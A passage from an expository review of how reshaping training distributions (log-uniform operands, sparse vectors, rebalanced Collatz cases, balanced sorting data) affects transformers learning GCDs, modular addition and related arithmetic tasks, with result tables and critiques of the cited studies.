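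|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 2 | 60.9% | 61.3% |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 9 | 71.2% | 71.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.4% | 84.7% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 97.0% | 96.8% |

Charton's appendix uses an incorrect formula for bases with several prime factors, so its predictions for some bases are too high, such as 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15. With the correct formula, the rules fit the measurements better than the paper suggests.

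Larger models scored about the same as small ones. In base 30, a one-layer model with about 300,000 weights scored 93.3%, and a 24-layer model with 714 million scored 93.4%. LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of network, predicted a similar number of GCDs correctly when trained on uniformly sampled pairs. What these models learned seems to depend more on the data and the base than on size or architecture.

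Which bases work well depends on the task. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers on a single Collatz step, which halves even numbers and turns an odd n into 3n + 1. In bases divisible by 3, the carry from each digit in 3n + 1 depends on that digit alone. The model needed about 400 training integers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6, but about 6,000 in base 8. With enough data, the model reached full accuracy in every base she tested, whereas with uniform GCD training, the base limited which answers a model ever got right.

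### One prime at a time

Charton describes the learning process as a sieve. At first, the model predicts a GCD of 1 for every pair. When it learns to recognize multiples of a prime, it splits each group of pairs it already distinguishes into pairs where both numbers are multiples of that prime and the rest. In base 2, for example, learning divisibility by 3 would add the GCDs 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 together.

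Accuracy therefore rises in steps. The base-30 model began with 17 correct GCDs. Around epoch 50 it learned 25, 50, 75 and 100. It learned 8, 24, 40 and 72 around epoch 220, and 27 and 54 at epoch 660, which brought the total to 27 correct GCDs. In base 30, the last two digits determine divisibility by 4, 9 and 25, but divisibility by 8 and 27 depends on the last three, which may be why the model learned them later.

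In large bases, models sometimes also learn small primes that do not divide the base. One base-1000 model correctly predicted 13 different GCDs after 84 epochs, and its training loss then stayed flat for about 100 epochs. Its accuracy on pairs with GCD 3 rose from 0.2% at epoch 188 to 93% at epoch 193, and by epoch 220 it correctly predicted 22 GCDs. Charton compares this to grokking, in which a model suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training set. The comparison is loose, since these models train on new pairs throughout and have no fixed set to memorize.

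The model usually learns small primes first, probably because its training data contains more of their multiples. Both numbers are divisible by 3 in one pair out of 9, but by 7 in only one out of 49. This process is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm, which finds any GCD by repeated division with remainder and would not require the model to learn each prime separately.

### Why small operands help

Charton varied the distributions of the operands (the two numbers in each pair) and the GCDs separately. The probability of a GCD k is proportional to 1/k² in the "natural" distribution and to 1/k in the log-uniform distribution, while all GCDs are equally likely in the uniform distribution. The log-uniform and uniform distributions include only GCDs from 1 to 100. Each figure is the number of GCDs up to 100 that the best of several models predicted correctly.

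| Training operands | Training GCDs | Base 10 | Base 1000 | Base 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Natural | 13 | 22 | 16 |
| Uniform | Log-uniform | 14 | 31 | 11 |
| Log-uniform | Natural | 48 | 71 | 65 |
| Log-uniform | Log-uniform | 65 | 91 | 88 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 17 | 95 | 99 |

When GCDs followed their natural distribution, models trained on uniformly sampled operands learned at most 38 GCDs in the main experiments, in base 420. Log-uniform sampling raised the maximum to 73, in base 2401.

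They also improved accuracy on the natural test set, from 84.7% to 97.6% in base 10. Both test sets still used uniform operands, so a model trained on the natural test set's own distribution was less accurate than one trained on a different distribution. Similarly, in the eigenvalue experiments, models trained on matrices with Gaussian spectra learned to compute the eigenvalues of Wigner matrices from fewer examples than models trained on Wigner matrices.

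Charton suggests that log-uniform sampling helps because the model can memorize the small cases it makes common, as children memorize multiplication tables, and that this helps the model learn larger ones. Easy and hard pairs stay mixed throughout training, so the model does not forget the easy ones, as it might if training moved on to harder pairs. No experiment tested whether memorization causes the gain.

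Log-uniform sampling produces fewer pairs with large GCDs than uniform sampling does, because two small numbers cannot have a large common divisor. A GCD of 100, for example, is only a little over half as common. This rules out the alternative explanation that log-uniform operands supply more pairs with large GCDs.

Number length may also matter. In base 1000, every number below 1,000 is a single digit, so about a quarter of log-uniform pairs consist of two one-digit numbers, compared with about one in a million uniform pairs.

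With log-uniform operands, the models still learned primes roughly in increasing order. The base-10 model had learned 2 and 5 by epoch 3, then learned 3 around epoch 25, 7 around epoch 220 and 11 around epoch 750. The 27 errors of the best base-2401 model followed the third rule. The model predicted 1 when the true GCD was any prime from 29 to 97, 2 for GCDs such as 58 and 62, 7 for 49, and 27 for 81.

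### Making large GCDs more common

The primes missing from that model are rare as GCDs. The table shows how often some GCDs occur in each kind of training data.

| GCD | Natural | Log-uniform | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 19.3% | 1% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 1.9% | 1% |
| 97 | 0.006% | 0.2% | 1% |

Sampling GCDs log-uniformly makes a GCD of 97 about 30 times as common in the training data. Combined with log-uniform operands, this sampling raised the number of correct GCDs from 48 to 65 in base 10 and from 71 to 91 in base 1000. The models with 91 correct GCDs had learned every prime up to 53 and every composite number up to 100.

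Without log-uniform operands, the change helped much less consistently. The count rose by one in base 10 and fell from 16 to 11 in base 2023, although one base-10,000 model reached 62. In base 30, the model learned 29 and 31, the numbers just below and just above the base, instead of small primes such as 7. Both have simple divisibility tests that use a number's digits, like those for 9 and 11 in base 10.

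When Charton added log-uniform GCDs to log-uniform operands, models predicted more GCDs correctly but were less accurate on random pairs. Accuracy on the natural test set fell from 97.6% to 94.3% in base 10 and from 99.1% to 97.9% in base 1000. The better training distribution therefore depends on whether the goal is to solve typical pairs or to cover many GCDs.

With log-uniform operands alone, the base 2 model scored 94.4% on the natural test set and got 25 GCDs right. When the GCDs were log-uniform too, it scored only 16.5% and got 17 right. Charton attributes this to the model failing to learn GCD 1 for lack of examples. That explanation is probably incomplete, since GCD 1 still made up 19% of the training data, and the models for bases 3 and 4 scored 93.7% and 91.3% with the same share.

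Charton also tried other GCD distributions for 17 large bases, always with log-uniform operands. Sampling each GCD k with probability proportional to 1/k^1.5 made little difference compared with the natural distribution. Probabilities proportional to 1/√k, which are closer to uniform than 1/k, brought the count to 92 in six of the bases.

### What goes wrong when all GCDs are equally common

When the base-10 model was trained on uniform operands and uniform GCDs, its accuracy on the natural test set became erratic. It was 81% at epoch 266, 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268. The number of GCDs it predicted correctly barely changed, but about half of them were different each time.

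The model was still sorting pairs into the same groups as before. One group contains all pairs whose GCD (1, 3, 7, 9 and so on) is divisible by neither 2 nor 5. If the model can't tell these pairs apart, its best guess is the most common GCD in the group. With natural GCDs, that is 1, which is right for about 84% of the group. With log-uniform GCDs, 1 is still the best guess but is right for only 40%. With uniform GCDs, the group contains 40 equally common values, so each is right for only 2.5%.

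Small changes in the model's weights can then change its answer for the whole group. Over five successive epochs, the most common answer for pairs with GCD 1 was, in turn, 1, 19, 73, 7 and 13. Since 61% of natural test pairs have GCD 1, accuracy rises by about 61 points whenever the group's answer becomes 1. The number of correct GCDs stays the same because each group contributes one, whichever member the model outputs.

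In base 1000, the model stopped giving one fixed answer per group. It learned multiples of 11 around epoch 220, before multiples of 3 and 7. By epoch 400, it gave 18 different answers for pairs with GCD 1, none more than 13% of the time, and the three rules no longer held. It then learned to tell individual GCDs apart, starting with the largest, whose groups have the fewest members. By epoch 740, it predicted 95 GCDs correctly. An appendix table lists 71 for the same base and training distribution, and Charton does not explain the difference. With some larger bases, models reached 99 correct GCDs.

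Accuracy remained weak on small GCDs. The base-1000 model was right on 43% of pairs with GCD 1, 74% with GCD 2 and 85% with GCD 3. Even if it were right on every other pair, its accuracy on random pairs would be about 60%, slightly below that of a model that always answers 1, although it was one of the best models in the study by the stratified score.

### Modular exponentiation

Sampling small operands more often also helped on a harder task. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, 2025) trained four-layer models to compute the remainder when aᵇ is divided by c. For example, 3⁴ = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Both a and b went up to one million, and c went up to 100.

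Small remainders are more common than large ones because a remainder must be smaller than c. The researchers therefore compared training on the natural distribution of remainders with training on a uniform one. They also compared uniform and log-uniform sampling of a and b. In the test set, both operands and remainders were uniformly distributed.

| Training operands | Natural remainders | Uniform remainders |
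|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 13.17% | 28.14% |
| Log-uniform | 80.39% | 79.16% |

The model that scored 28.14% had trained on the same distribution as the test set, but both models with log-uniform operands did far better. Africa and colleagues suggest that log-uniform operands help by correcting the imbalance among remainders. But making the remainders uniform removes that imbalance directly and raised accuracy only to 28.14%, so most of the gain must have another cause. A plausible cause is the larger share of easy cases, since about 10% of problems have an exponent of 0, 1 or 2 under log-uniform sampling, compared with about three in a million under uniform sampling.

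The model learned in steps here too. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy rose from 20% to 100% when c was a multiple of 23 (23, 46, 69 or 92). These results come from a single random seed, but a gap of more than 50 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Charton and Narayanan found no comparable gain from rebalancing the data for long Collatz steps, so the benefit does not extend to all arithmetic.

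## Why do sums with many zeros teach modular addition?

Small operands helped Charton's models learn a larger number of common divisors. In modular addition, whether a transformer learns the task at all can depend on a similar supply of easy problems.

The task is to add N whole numbers, each from 0 to q − 1, and give the remainder when the sum is divided by q. The sum wraps around each time it reaches a multiple of q, as on a clock, so with q = 12, 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 gives 10. Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained transformers on this task because it is central to a cryptographic problem they wanted to attack. The best earlier models they list could add six numbers modulo 23, or two numbers modulo 1000 with 73% accuracy.

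### Why long sums are hard

In what I will call default sampling, every number is drawn uniformly from 0 to q − 1. With N = 16 and q = 257, the sum averages 2,048 and wraps around the modulus about eight times. If a model adds 15 of the numbers but ignores the last, its answer in ordinary addition would be too low by 128 on average, or about 6% of the total. Modulo 257, the missing number is equally likely to shift the answer by any amount from 0 to 256, so the model does no better than guessing. Gradient descent relies on small changes that lower the loss, but under default sampling, learning to add one more number lowers it only if the model already handles all the others.

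*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) describes a general form of this difficulty. For parities (sums modulo 2) and similar families of functions, the gradient carries little information about which function is the true rule, unless someone carefully tunes the input distribution. In Saxena's task, the rule is known to use every number, so the model does not have to learn which ones matter. But *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites a proof that even a single fixed parity over many inputs can be hard to learn.

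Sums with few nonzero numbers avoid the problem. If only one number is nonzero, the answer is that number, and if two are nonzero, the sum wraps at most once. Default sampling almost never produces such cases. Each number is nonzero with probability 256/257, so all 16 are nonzero with probability (256/257)¹⁶, or about 94%. The chance of eight or more zeros is less than one in a quadrillion, so a training set of ten million vectors will almost certainly not contain any such vector.

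### Choosing how many numbers to fill in

Saxena and colleagues changed the generator so that it makes each training vector in three steps:

1. Draw n, the number of entries to fill, from a chosen distribution.
2. Draw n values uniformly from 0 to q − 1 and add N − n zeros.
3. Shuffle the vector so that the zeros fall in random places.

They tried two main distributions for n:

uniform: P(n) = 1/N

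inverse square root: P(n) = c / √(N − n + 1)

The constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. The paper calls the variable in the second formula the number of zeros, but its description of the data fits only if the variable is the number of filled entries. For N = 16, the inverse-square-root formula gives a 15% chance that all 16 entries are filled, a 5% chance that eight are and a 3.8% chance that only one is. About a third of the vectors are at least half zeros, compared with half under the uniform choice, where only 6% are completely filled.

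The main models had four layers and trained on ten million different vectors, each used about ten times. The test vectors all came from default sampling. An answer counted as correct if it was off from the true answer by no more than 0.5% of q, measured around the circle so that 0 and q − 1 are neighbors. For N = 16 and q = 257, a baseline transformer with default training data and an ordinary loss scored 1.3%, about what guessing would give. With inverse-square-root sampling and the two other changes described below, the score was 99.8%.

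| Numbers added | q = 257 | q = 3,329 | q = 42,899 | q = 974,269 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 98.9% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| 128 | 96.1% | 92.9% | 94.1% | 93.3% |

The tolerance allows much larger errors for large q, from one at q = 257 to 4,871 at q = 974,269. The first version of the study, from October 2024, used 12-layer models and also counted exact answers. When these models added 100 numbers, they were exactly right 97.8% of the time for q = 257, 70.6% for q = 769 and 20.7% for q = 3,329, although the paper reports that consistently more than 99.5% of answers were off by no more than 0.5% of q. The models for large q have therefore learned to approximate the sum modulo q far better than by guessing, but they often miss the exact value.

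### Was it the data?

The successful models differed from the baseline in two other ways. First, they used an angular encoding, which represents a number t as the point at angle 2πt/q on a circle and so puts q − 1 next to 0. Second, their loss function had an extra term that penalizes predictions near the center of the circle. A model that cannot predict the answer gets the lowest squared error by always predicting the center, where the expected error is 1, compared with 2 for a guess on the circle. Some models got stuck there. The extra term is proportional to r² + 1/r², where r is the distance of the prediction from the center, so it is smallest at r = 1 and grows without limit as r approaches zero.

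The 2024 experiments let us separate the effects of the encoding from those of the data. All models in this table used the extra loss term, and the scores are for exact answers.

| Training data | Input encoding | Output encoding | N = 20, q = 257 | N = 50, q = 257 | N = 20, q = 769 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Angular | Angular | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Sparse | Integer | Integer | 73.2% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
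| Sparse | Angular | Integer | 82.5% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Sparse | Integer | Angular | 99.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Sparse | Angular | Angular | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% |

Without sparse vectors, the model did no better than guessing in any of the three settings, even with angular inputs and outputs. With sparse vectors and no angular encoding, it learned to add 20 numbers modulo 257 fairly well but failed in the two harder settings. There, it reached high accuracy only with both sparse vectors and the angular output.

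The loss term mainly made training more reliable. In four runs with N = 20 and q = 257, models trained with plain squared error averaged 77.2%, and the worst scored 53.8%. With the term, the worst run scored 99.8%. The term hardly mattered in the later four-layer models. For N = 16 and q = 257, they scored 99.8% with it and 99.9% without it.

Another comparison is the number of training examples, in millions, needed to reach 90% test accuracy and a low loss at q = 3,329. The middle column uses the training settings that worked best for default data, so its difference from the first column comes from the data alone.

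| Numbers added | Default data | Sparse data, same settings | Sparse data, own best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 12.85 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| 15 | 51.1 | 8.15 | 1.3 |
| 18 | Never | 9.35 | 1.75 |

Sparse vectors barely help with sums of six numbers unless the settings change too. They help more with longer sums. Saxena and colleagues describe the growth as exponential for default data and linear for sparse data. Five lengths are too few to establish either curve, but the gap between the two kinds of data is clear.

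### Easy sums first, without a schedule

Saxena and colleagues trained a model for N = 64 and q = 257 and, during training, measured its accuracy separately for each number of nonzero entries in the input vector. The model became accurate on the sparsest vectors first and on fuller ones in later epochs, even though every batch came from the same mixture of sparse and fuller vectors.

A curriculum, which changes the training distribution over time, is the usual way to impose such an order. To compare this with the fixed mixture, the team split the same data into vectors with at least half their entries zero and all other vectors. They trained the model on the sparse vectors first, then on either the other vectors or the full dataset. They tried switching after 1%, 3% or 10% of training, or once the loss fell below one of two thresholds, and also varied the learning rate and weight decay. The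 curriculum's results depended heavily on these choices, while the fixed mixture converged consistently and had no switching point to tune.

Some theory favors the curriculum. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) study parities on a mixture of sparse and dense inputs. They prove that, in some cases, a two-layer network trained on the sparse inputs first can learn parities of large degree, while no fully connected network can learn them from the same examples in random order without additional training steps. This is compatible with Saxena's result, because the theorem limits the number of steps and does not rule out that a mixture works with longer training. The theorem does suggest that mixing is a disadvantage when training is short.

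More recent experiments also support mixtures. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find the parity of 12 hidden bits out of 25, with 10% of the labels wrong. Training on the bits alone failed. The task became learnable when they added hints giving the parity of the first hidden bit, the first two, and so on, then removed the hints one at a time in a curriculum. Training on an equal mixture of all the stages worked as well. They found a similar result with transformers that add a sequence of numbers modulo n and write out some of the intermediate totals. When the transformers wrote out every step, the one trained on a mixture did better on unusual inputs than the one trained with a curriculum. The easy examples in these experiments have more hints, not more zeros, so the advantage of a fixed mixture is not specific to sparse vectors.

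### Copying, recall and polynomials

Saxena and colleagues report that their methods also helped models learn three standard test tasks: copying a sequence, associative recall (returning the value paired with a given key) and parity. Parity is modular addition with q = 2, so the benefit there is expected. Copying and recall involve no sums that wrap around, which suggests that easy examples can also help in another way.

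In their polynomial experiments, models had to add two polynomials of degree up to 64 or 128, with coefficients modulo 3,329. Each coefficient of the answer is a sum of only two numbers, which a model could memorize, but the model has to find the right two among all the others. Models solved over 99% of these problems with sparse training and none with default training. Setting most coefficients to zero probably makes it easier for the model to discover which positions belong together.

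Saxena and colleagues found that another fixed number can replace zero in the modular addition data. The sum of a vector that repeats a large number still wraps around the modulus many times, so fewer wraps cannot be the whole explanation. Like zeros, other repeated values leave fewer unpredictable numbers to add.

### A large divergence from the test set

To measure how far the training data were from the test data, the team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

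D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

As before, P is the training distribution and Q the test distribution. The divergence is zero if P and Q are equal, and large if typical training problems are very rare under Q. For N = 16 and q = 257, it is 25.2 with inverse-square-root sampling of n and 35.4 with uniform sampling. At 25.2, a typical training vector is roughly 90 billion times as likely under P as under Q.

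The 2024 version reports divergences and exact accuracy for longer sums, all with q = 257. The distribution labeled "inverse" has slightly fewer sparse vectors than the inverse-square-root one.

| Distribution of n | N = 20: divergence | N = 20: accuracy | N = 50: divergence | N = 50: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default sampling | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0.4% |
| Inverse | 29.9 | 99.6% | 69.9 | 97.2% |
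| Inverse square root | 31.4 | 99.9% | 77.0 | 99.5% |
| Uniform | 44.4 | 94.5% | 112.3 | 86.2% |

The model learned nothing from training data with the same distribution as the test data, at least with this amount of training. This is stronger evidence against always matching the training and test distributions than the GCD results, where matched training still worked to some extent.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that an intermediate divergence works best. I doubt that the divergence itself is what matters. A generator that always put zeros in the same five of 20 places would have a divergence of 27.7, close to the best values in the table. But it would produce neither short sums nor full ones, so it would probably fail.

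The formula also gives a misleading impression of distance because it averages over training problems. When the inverse-square-root generator fills all 16 entries, it matches default sampling, which is the test distribution. This happens in 15% of training vectors, so the error rate on the test can be at most 1/0.15, or 6.7, times the error rate on the training distribution. Exchanging P and Q reduces the divergence from 25.2 to less than 2. The sparse generator adds easy problems while keeping many hard ones. Uniform sampling of n keeps fewer hard problems. At N = 50, it fills every entry in 2% of vectors, compared with about 8% for the inverse square root, which may be why it did worse.

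Several theoretical results also show that a mismatch can help. *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the proportions of a training mixture can improve test performance even if its parts are unrelated. Suppose that 90% of test problems are of one kind and 10% of another, and that the error on each kind is inversely proportional to its number of training examples. The best training split is then 75% to 25%, which lowers the average error by 20% compared with matching the test, a much smaller gain than the jump from guessing to 99.8%.

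A closer parallel is that changing the training distribution can reduce the computation needed to learn a task. In *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, Pérez-Guijarro (2025) proves that some tasks can be learned in a reasonable time from another distribution but not from the test distribution itself, even with the best efficient learning algorithm for each. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. In one construction, a secret key of n bits determines the rule, and the answers to n special inputs reveal the key. Training on only those inputs therefore reveals the rule, while uniform sampling from all 2ⁿ inputs will practically never find them. With unlimited computing time, a learner could work out the rule from a moderate number of uniform examples. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the construction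 is artificial, but sparse sums may play a similar role to the special inputs. In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a well-chosen training distribution can make a task easier to learn.

### Changing the answers instead of the inputs

Another solution is to change the labels instead of the inputs. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya et al., 2026) kept default sampling for training and changed some of the labels. With probability r, the model had to give the sum modulo Kq instead of q, with K between 4 and 9 and r between 0.1 and 0.4. The sum wraps around fewer times modulo Kq, and the answer modulo Kq determines the answer modulo q. Ignoring one number also moves the answer by less than 1/K of the way around the larger circle, so the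 model can lower its loss with each number it learns to include.

With 100,000 training examples, this method gave the exact sum of 16 numbers modulo 257 in 93.0% of cases, while the sparse method reached 63.8% with a million examples. For 128 numbers modulo 974,269 and a million examples, 97.0% of this method's answers had an error within 5% of the modulus, compared with 9.5% for the sparse method. With ten million examples, this method reached 100.0% and the sparse method 93.9%.

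The comparison may be somewhat unfair to sparse sampling. Saxena's own model for that last setting, also trained on ten million different examples, had 97.4% of its answers within 1% of q, so the rerun did worse even though it was judged by a looser standard. Kikuchi and colleagues also tested 16 variants of the architecture on sums of eight numbers modulo 97. The sparse method's scores varied more, from 0.9% to 98.5%, while theirs ranged from 14.2% to 92.5%. The sparse method's two best results came from variants with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout lowered their method's scores to 35% or less, and the main comparison did not use dropout.

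Kikuchi and colleagues also prove that if a sparsely trained model still makes errors on vectors without zeros, nearly all of that error carries over to the test, because such vectors dominate the test. But sparse training also includes vectors without zeros, so the model can learn to avoid those errors. The stronger argument for their approach is that their generator uses all its examples on the kind of vector that appears in the test, and still gives gradient descent an easier problem to start from.

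## When does changing the natural distribution make a model worse?

Adding small operands helped models find common divisors, and adding zeros helped them learn modular addition. But a similar change hurt models on the Collatz problem. When Charton and Narayanan made rare cases more common in their training data, accuracy fell from between 25% and 89% to about zero in 28 of the 56 number bases they tried.

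The natural distribution of a property, such as the GCD of a pair, is the one that results from drawing the inputs uniformly. Rebalancing makes the property's rare values more common.

### Two loops of variable length

A long Collatz step starts from an odd number n, replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd again. From 19, the step goes

19 → 29 → 44 → 22 → 11

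This takes two up-steps and two halvings. With k up-steps and k′ halvings, the answer is

κ(n) = ((3/2)ᵏ · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

For 19, that gives (9/4 × 20 − 1)/4 = 44/4 = 11.

The binary form of n determines both counts. The number of ones at its right end is k, so 19, which is 10011 in binary, has k = 2. Charton and Narayanan prove that each k has its own repeating pattern of bits, and k′ is the number of bits at the right end of n that match this pattern, minus k. For k = 2, the pattern ends in 11100011, which matches 10011 on the last four bits, so k′ = 4 − 2 = 2. Every number that ends in 10011 has the same two counts. For example, 51 goes to 77, 116, 58 and 29. The repeating block has 2 bits for k = 1, 6 for k = 2 and 18 for k = 3, so the rule for k′ becomes more complicated as k grows.

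Half of all odd numbers end in exactly one 1, a quarter in exactly two, and so on, so k has probability 2⁻ᵏ. The count k′ follows the same distribution and is independent of k, so a pair (k, k′) has a natural frequency of 2^−(k+k′). This is 25% for (1, 1) and 6.25% for (2, 2), the pair in the example.

### One more bit at a time

Models in every base learned these pairs in the same order, and accuracy jumped each time they added new ones.

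| Newly learned pairs (k, k′) | Share of odd numbers | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 25% | 25% |
| (2, 1) | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 12.5% and 6.25% | 56.25% |
| (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 6.25%, 6.25% and 3.1% | 71.9% |

The base-3 model never got past the first row, and the base-11 model stopped at the second. Given 19, a model at that stage does one halving too few and answers 22 instead of 11. In odd bases, about 70% of wrong answers were exactly the right answer times a power of two.

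Models learned the pairs roughly, but not exactly, in order of frequency. The pairs (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally common, yet models learned (2, 1) first. They learned (3, 1) together with (1, 2), although (1, 2) is twice as common. Charton and Narayanan describe the models as learning one more bit of the binary ending at each stage. Common pairs also have short endings, so natural data cannot show whether frequency or the number of bits determines the order.

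### Rebalancing the up-steps

Large values of k might be hard to learn only because they are rare. To test this, Charton and Narayanan drew k from 1 to 16, either uniformly or with probability proportional to 1/k (log-uniform), then picked a random number with that k. They left the test set and the distribution of k′ unchanged and trained on 600 million examples. The averages in the last three rows are calculated from their results for individual bases.

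| Base | Natural k | Log-uniform k | Uniform k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 89.5% | 87.2% | 49.3% |
| 33 | 89.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Average of 14 bases divisible by 4 | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| Average of 14 other even bases | 91.1% | 91.4% | 84.3% |
| Average of 28 odd bases | 61.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

No odd-base model scored above 1.3% after rebalancing. Among the even bases, log-uniform k made little difference on average, while uniform k lowered accuracy in 22 of 28. Differences of a few points mean little, since the base-46 model trained on natural data scored 82.5% in this comparison but over 88% in the main experiment.

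The averages suggest that the damage depends on how easily a model can read a number's last bits from its digits. In a base divisible by 4, the last digit determines at least the last two bits. In other even bases, it determines only the last bit, and in odd bases, that bit depends on all the digits.

The base 24 results also show that rebalancing can work as intended. The model trained on natural data never solved a problem with k of 11 or more, and it solved only 43% of those with k = 10. Problems with k of at least 11 make up about 0.1% of the test set, so the rebalanced model must have solved roughly half of them or more to get a score that rounds to 100.0%. Most of this gain doesn't show up in scores on the natural test set, but on a test set with equally many problems for each k from 1 to 16, the original model could have scored at most 59%. Charton and Narayanan did not report such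 a test.

### Why might odd bases need the natural skew?

Charton and Narayanan suggest that, at least in odd bases, the learning pattern emerges only if k and k′ follow their natural, highly skewed distribution. Their experiment supports this for k but does not show why.

A shortage of examples of the easiest pair, (1, 1), does not explain the failure. That pair makes up 25% of natural data, 15% of the log-uniform data and 3% of the uniform data. At 15%, it is still more common than (2, 1) is in natural data, from which nearly all odd-base models learned (2, 1). But they learned (2, 1) after (1, 1), so a model may need one dominant pair to start learning.

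One conjecture is that this happens because the model writes the leading digits of its answer first, and those depend on k and k′. Until it can read the binary ending, it does best by assuming the same pair (k, k′) for every number. With natural data, assuming (1, 1) gives a completely correct answer a quarter of the time, which may be enough for the model to learn the arithmetic before it learns to tell the pairs apart.

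The same skew can also hinder learning. Charton and Narayanan trained other models to output only k and k′, without calculating κ(n). With natural data, odd-base models always answered (1, 1) and stayed at 25% accuracy. That answer gets at least one of the two numbers right in 75% of cases. They suggest that this makes the loss very flat around the solution, so it is hard to escape. They did not try rebalancing on this simpler task.

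They also did not rebalance k′, try a milder change in k, start with natural data and switch later, or sample n itself log-uniformly. For the GCD, log-uniform operands brought the most reliable gains. Changing only the distribution of GCDs is the closer parallel to changing k, and it had mixed results, so the two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest.

### Learning the highest digit first

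Ordinary addition provides more direct evidence that learning one part of a task can depend on learning another part first. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. People start with the units, because each column needs the carry from the column to its right. The models instead learned the thousands digit of the sum first, then the hundreds, tens and units. They learned the digits in this order even when they had to write the units digit first. A model ten times larger and a pretrained language model with a billion parameters also learned the higher digits first.

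The training distribution helps explain this order. With uniform sampling, a single digit of one operand gives no information about the units digit of the sum, because the other three numbers can shift it to any value. But a large hundreds digit makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so the model can start with the thousands digit.

Lower digits become easier to predict once the model has some information about carries. Suppose one of the four numbers ends in 7 and the units column produces no carry. The four units digits then add up to at most 9, so the sum must end in 7, 8 or 9. The researchers measured these dependencies as mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The training loss fell sharply when the model's predictions began to reflect each dependency.

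They then removed the first step by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, and the model learned none of the lower digits. Because the random labels themselves might have disrupted training, they also trained on correct answers with no loss on the thousands digit. With the units digit written first, error rates on the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing.

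The order differs in other tasks. Models learned to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit by working from both ends of the product at once. They learned several skills in parallel when comparing and sorting numbers. The paper calls such departures from the textbook order "shattered compositionality", especially when the partly learned skills interfere with each other.

### When uniform sampling hides a missing skill

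Sorting is a case where uniform sampling leaves a gap and rebalancing is the obvious remedy. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to sort four numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999. It reached perfect accuracy on problems like those in training, but it failed on two kinds of rare problem:

- When all four numbers shared their first three digits, it put the fourth digits in the right order only about 70% of the time.
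- When the numbers had one, two, three and four digits, as in 15, 4, 5303, 920, its accuracy stayed below 10%.

Uniform sampling rarely produces either kind. Only about 0.5% of examples contain even two four-digit numbers with the same first three digits. About one in 57,000 has a number of each length, or about two in the 100,000-example training set used for sorting.

To fill these gaps, the researchers used what they call doubly balanced sampling. Each number is equally likely to have three or four digits, and the generator makes all four numbers share zero, one or two leading digits, also with equal probability. Their data for comparing two numbers are balanced in a similar way, with five equally common groups of pairs that share from zero to four leading digits. With uniform sampling, only one in 900 pairs of four-digit numbers shares its first three digits.

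Doubly balanced training still produced some strange errors. When sorting a list that included 6589 and 6682, for example, the model sometimes swapped their last digits and wrote 6582 and 6689. It made this type of error on 6.6% of lists where the second and fourth digits of two such numbers were in opposite orders, and on 3.6% where they were in the same order. Its overall error rate on ordinary test problems was 1.7%.

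The model also needed more training on the balanced data. It took 310 steps to reach 80% accuracy at comparing first digits, compared with 130 when all numbers had four digits and it did not have to learn about length. The new data also left out numbers with one or two digits, so they do not fully cover the second failure.

Some models can handle inputs that are rare in training without any change to the data. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different integers drawn uniformly from a fixed range. All the models they compared had perfect measured accuracy. Those that used both attention layers to sort could also sort shuffled consecutive integers, which uniform sampling almost never produces, but those that used only the first layer failed. The data were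 the same in every run, so the initial weights determined which solution a model learned.

### Does frequency set the learning order?

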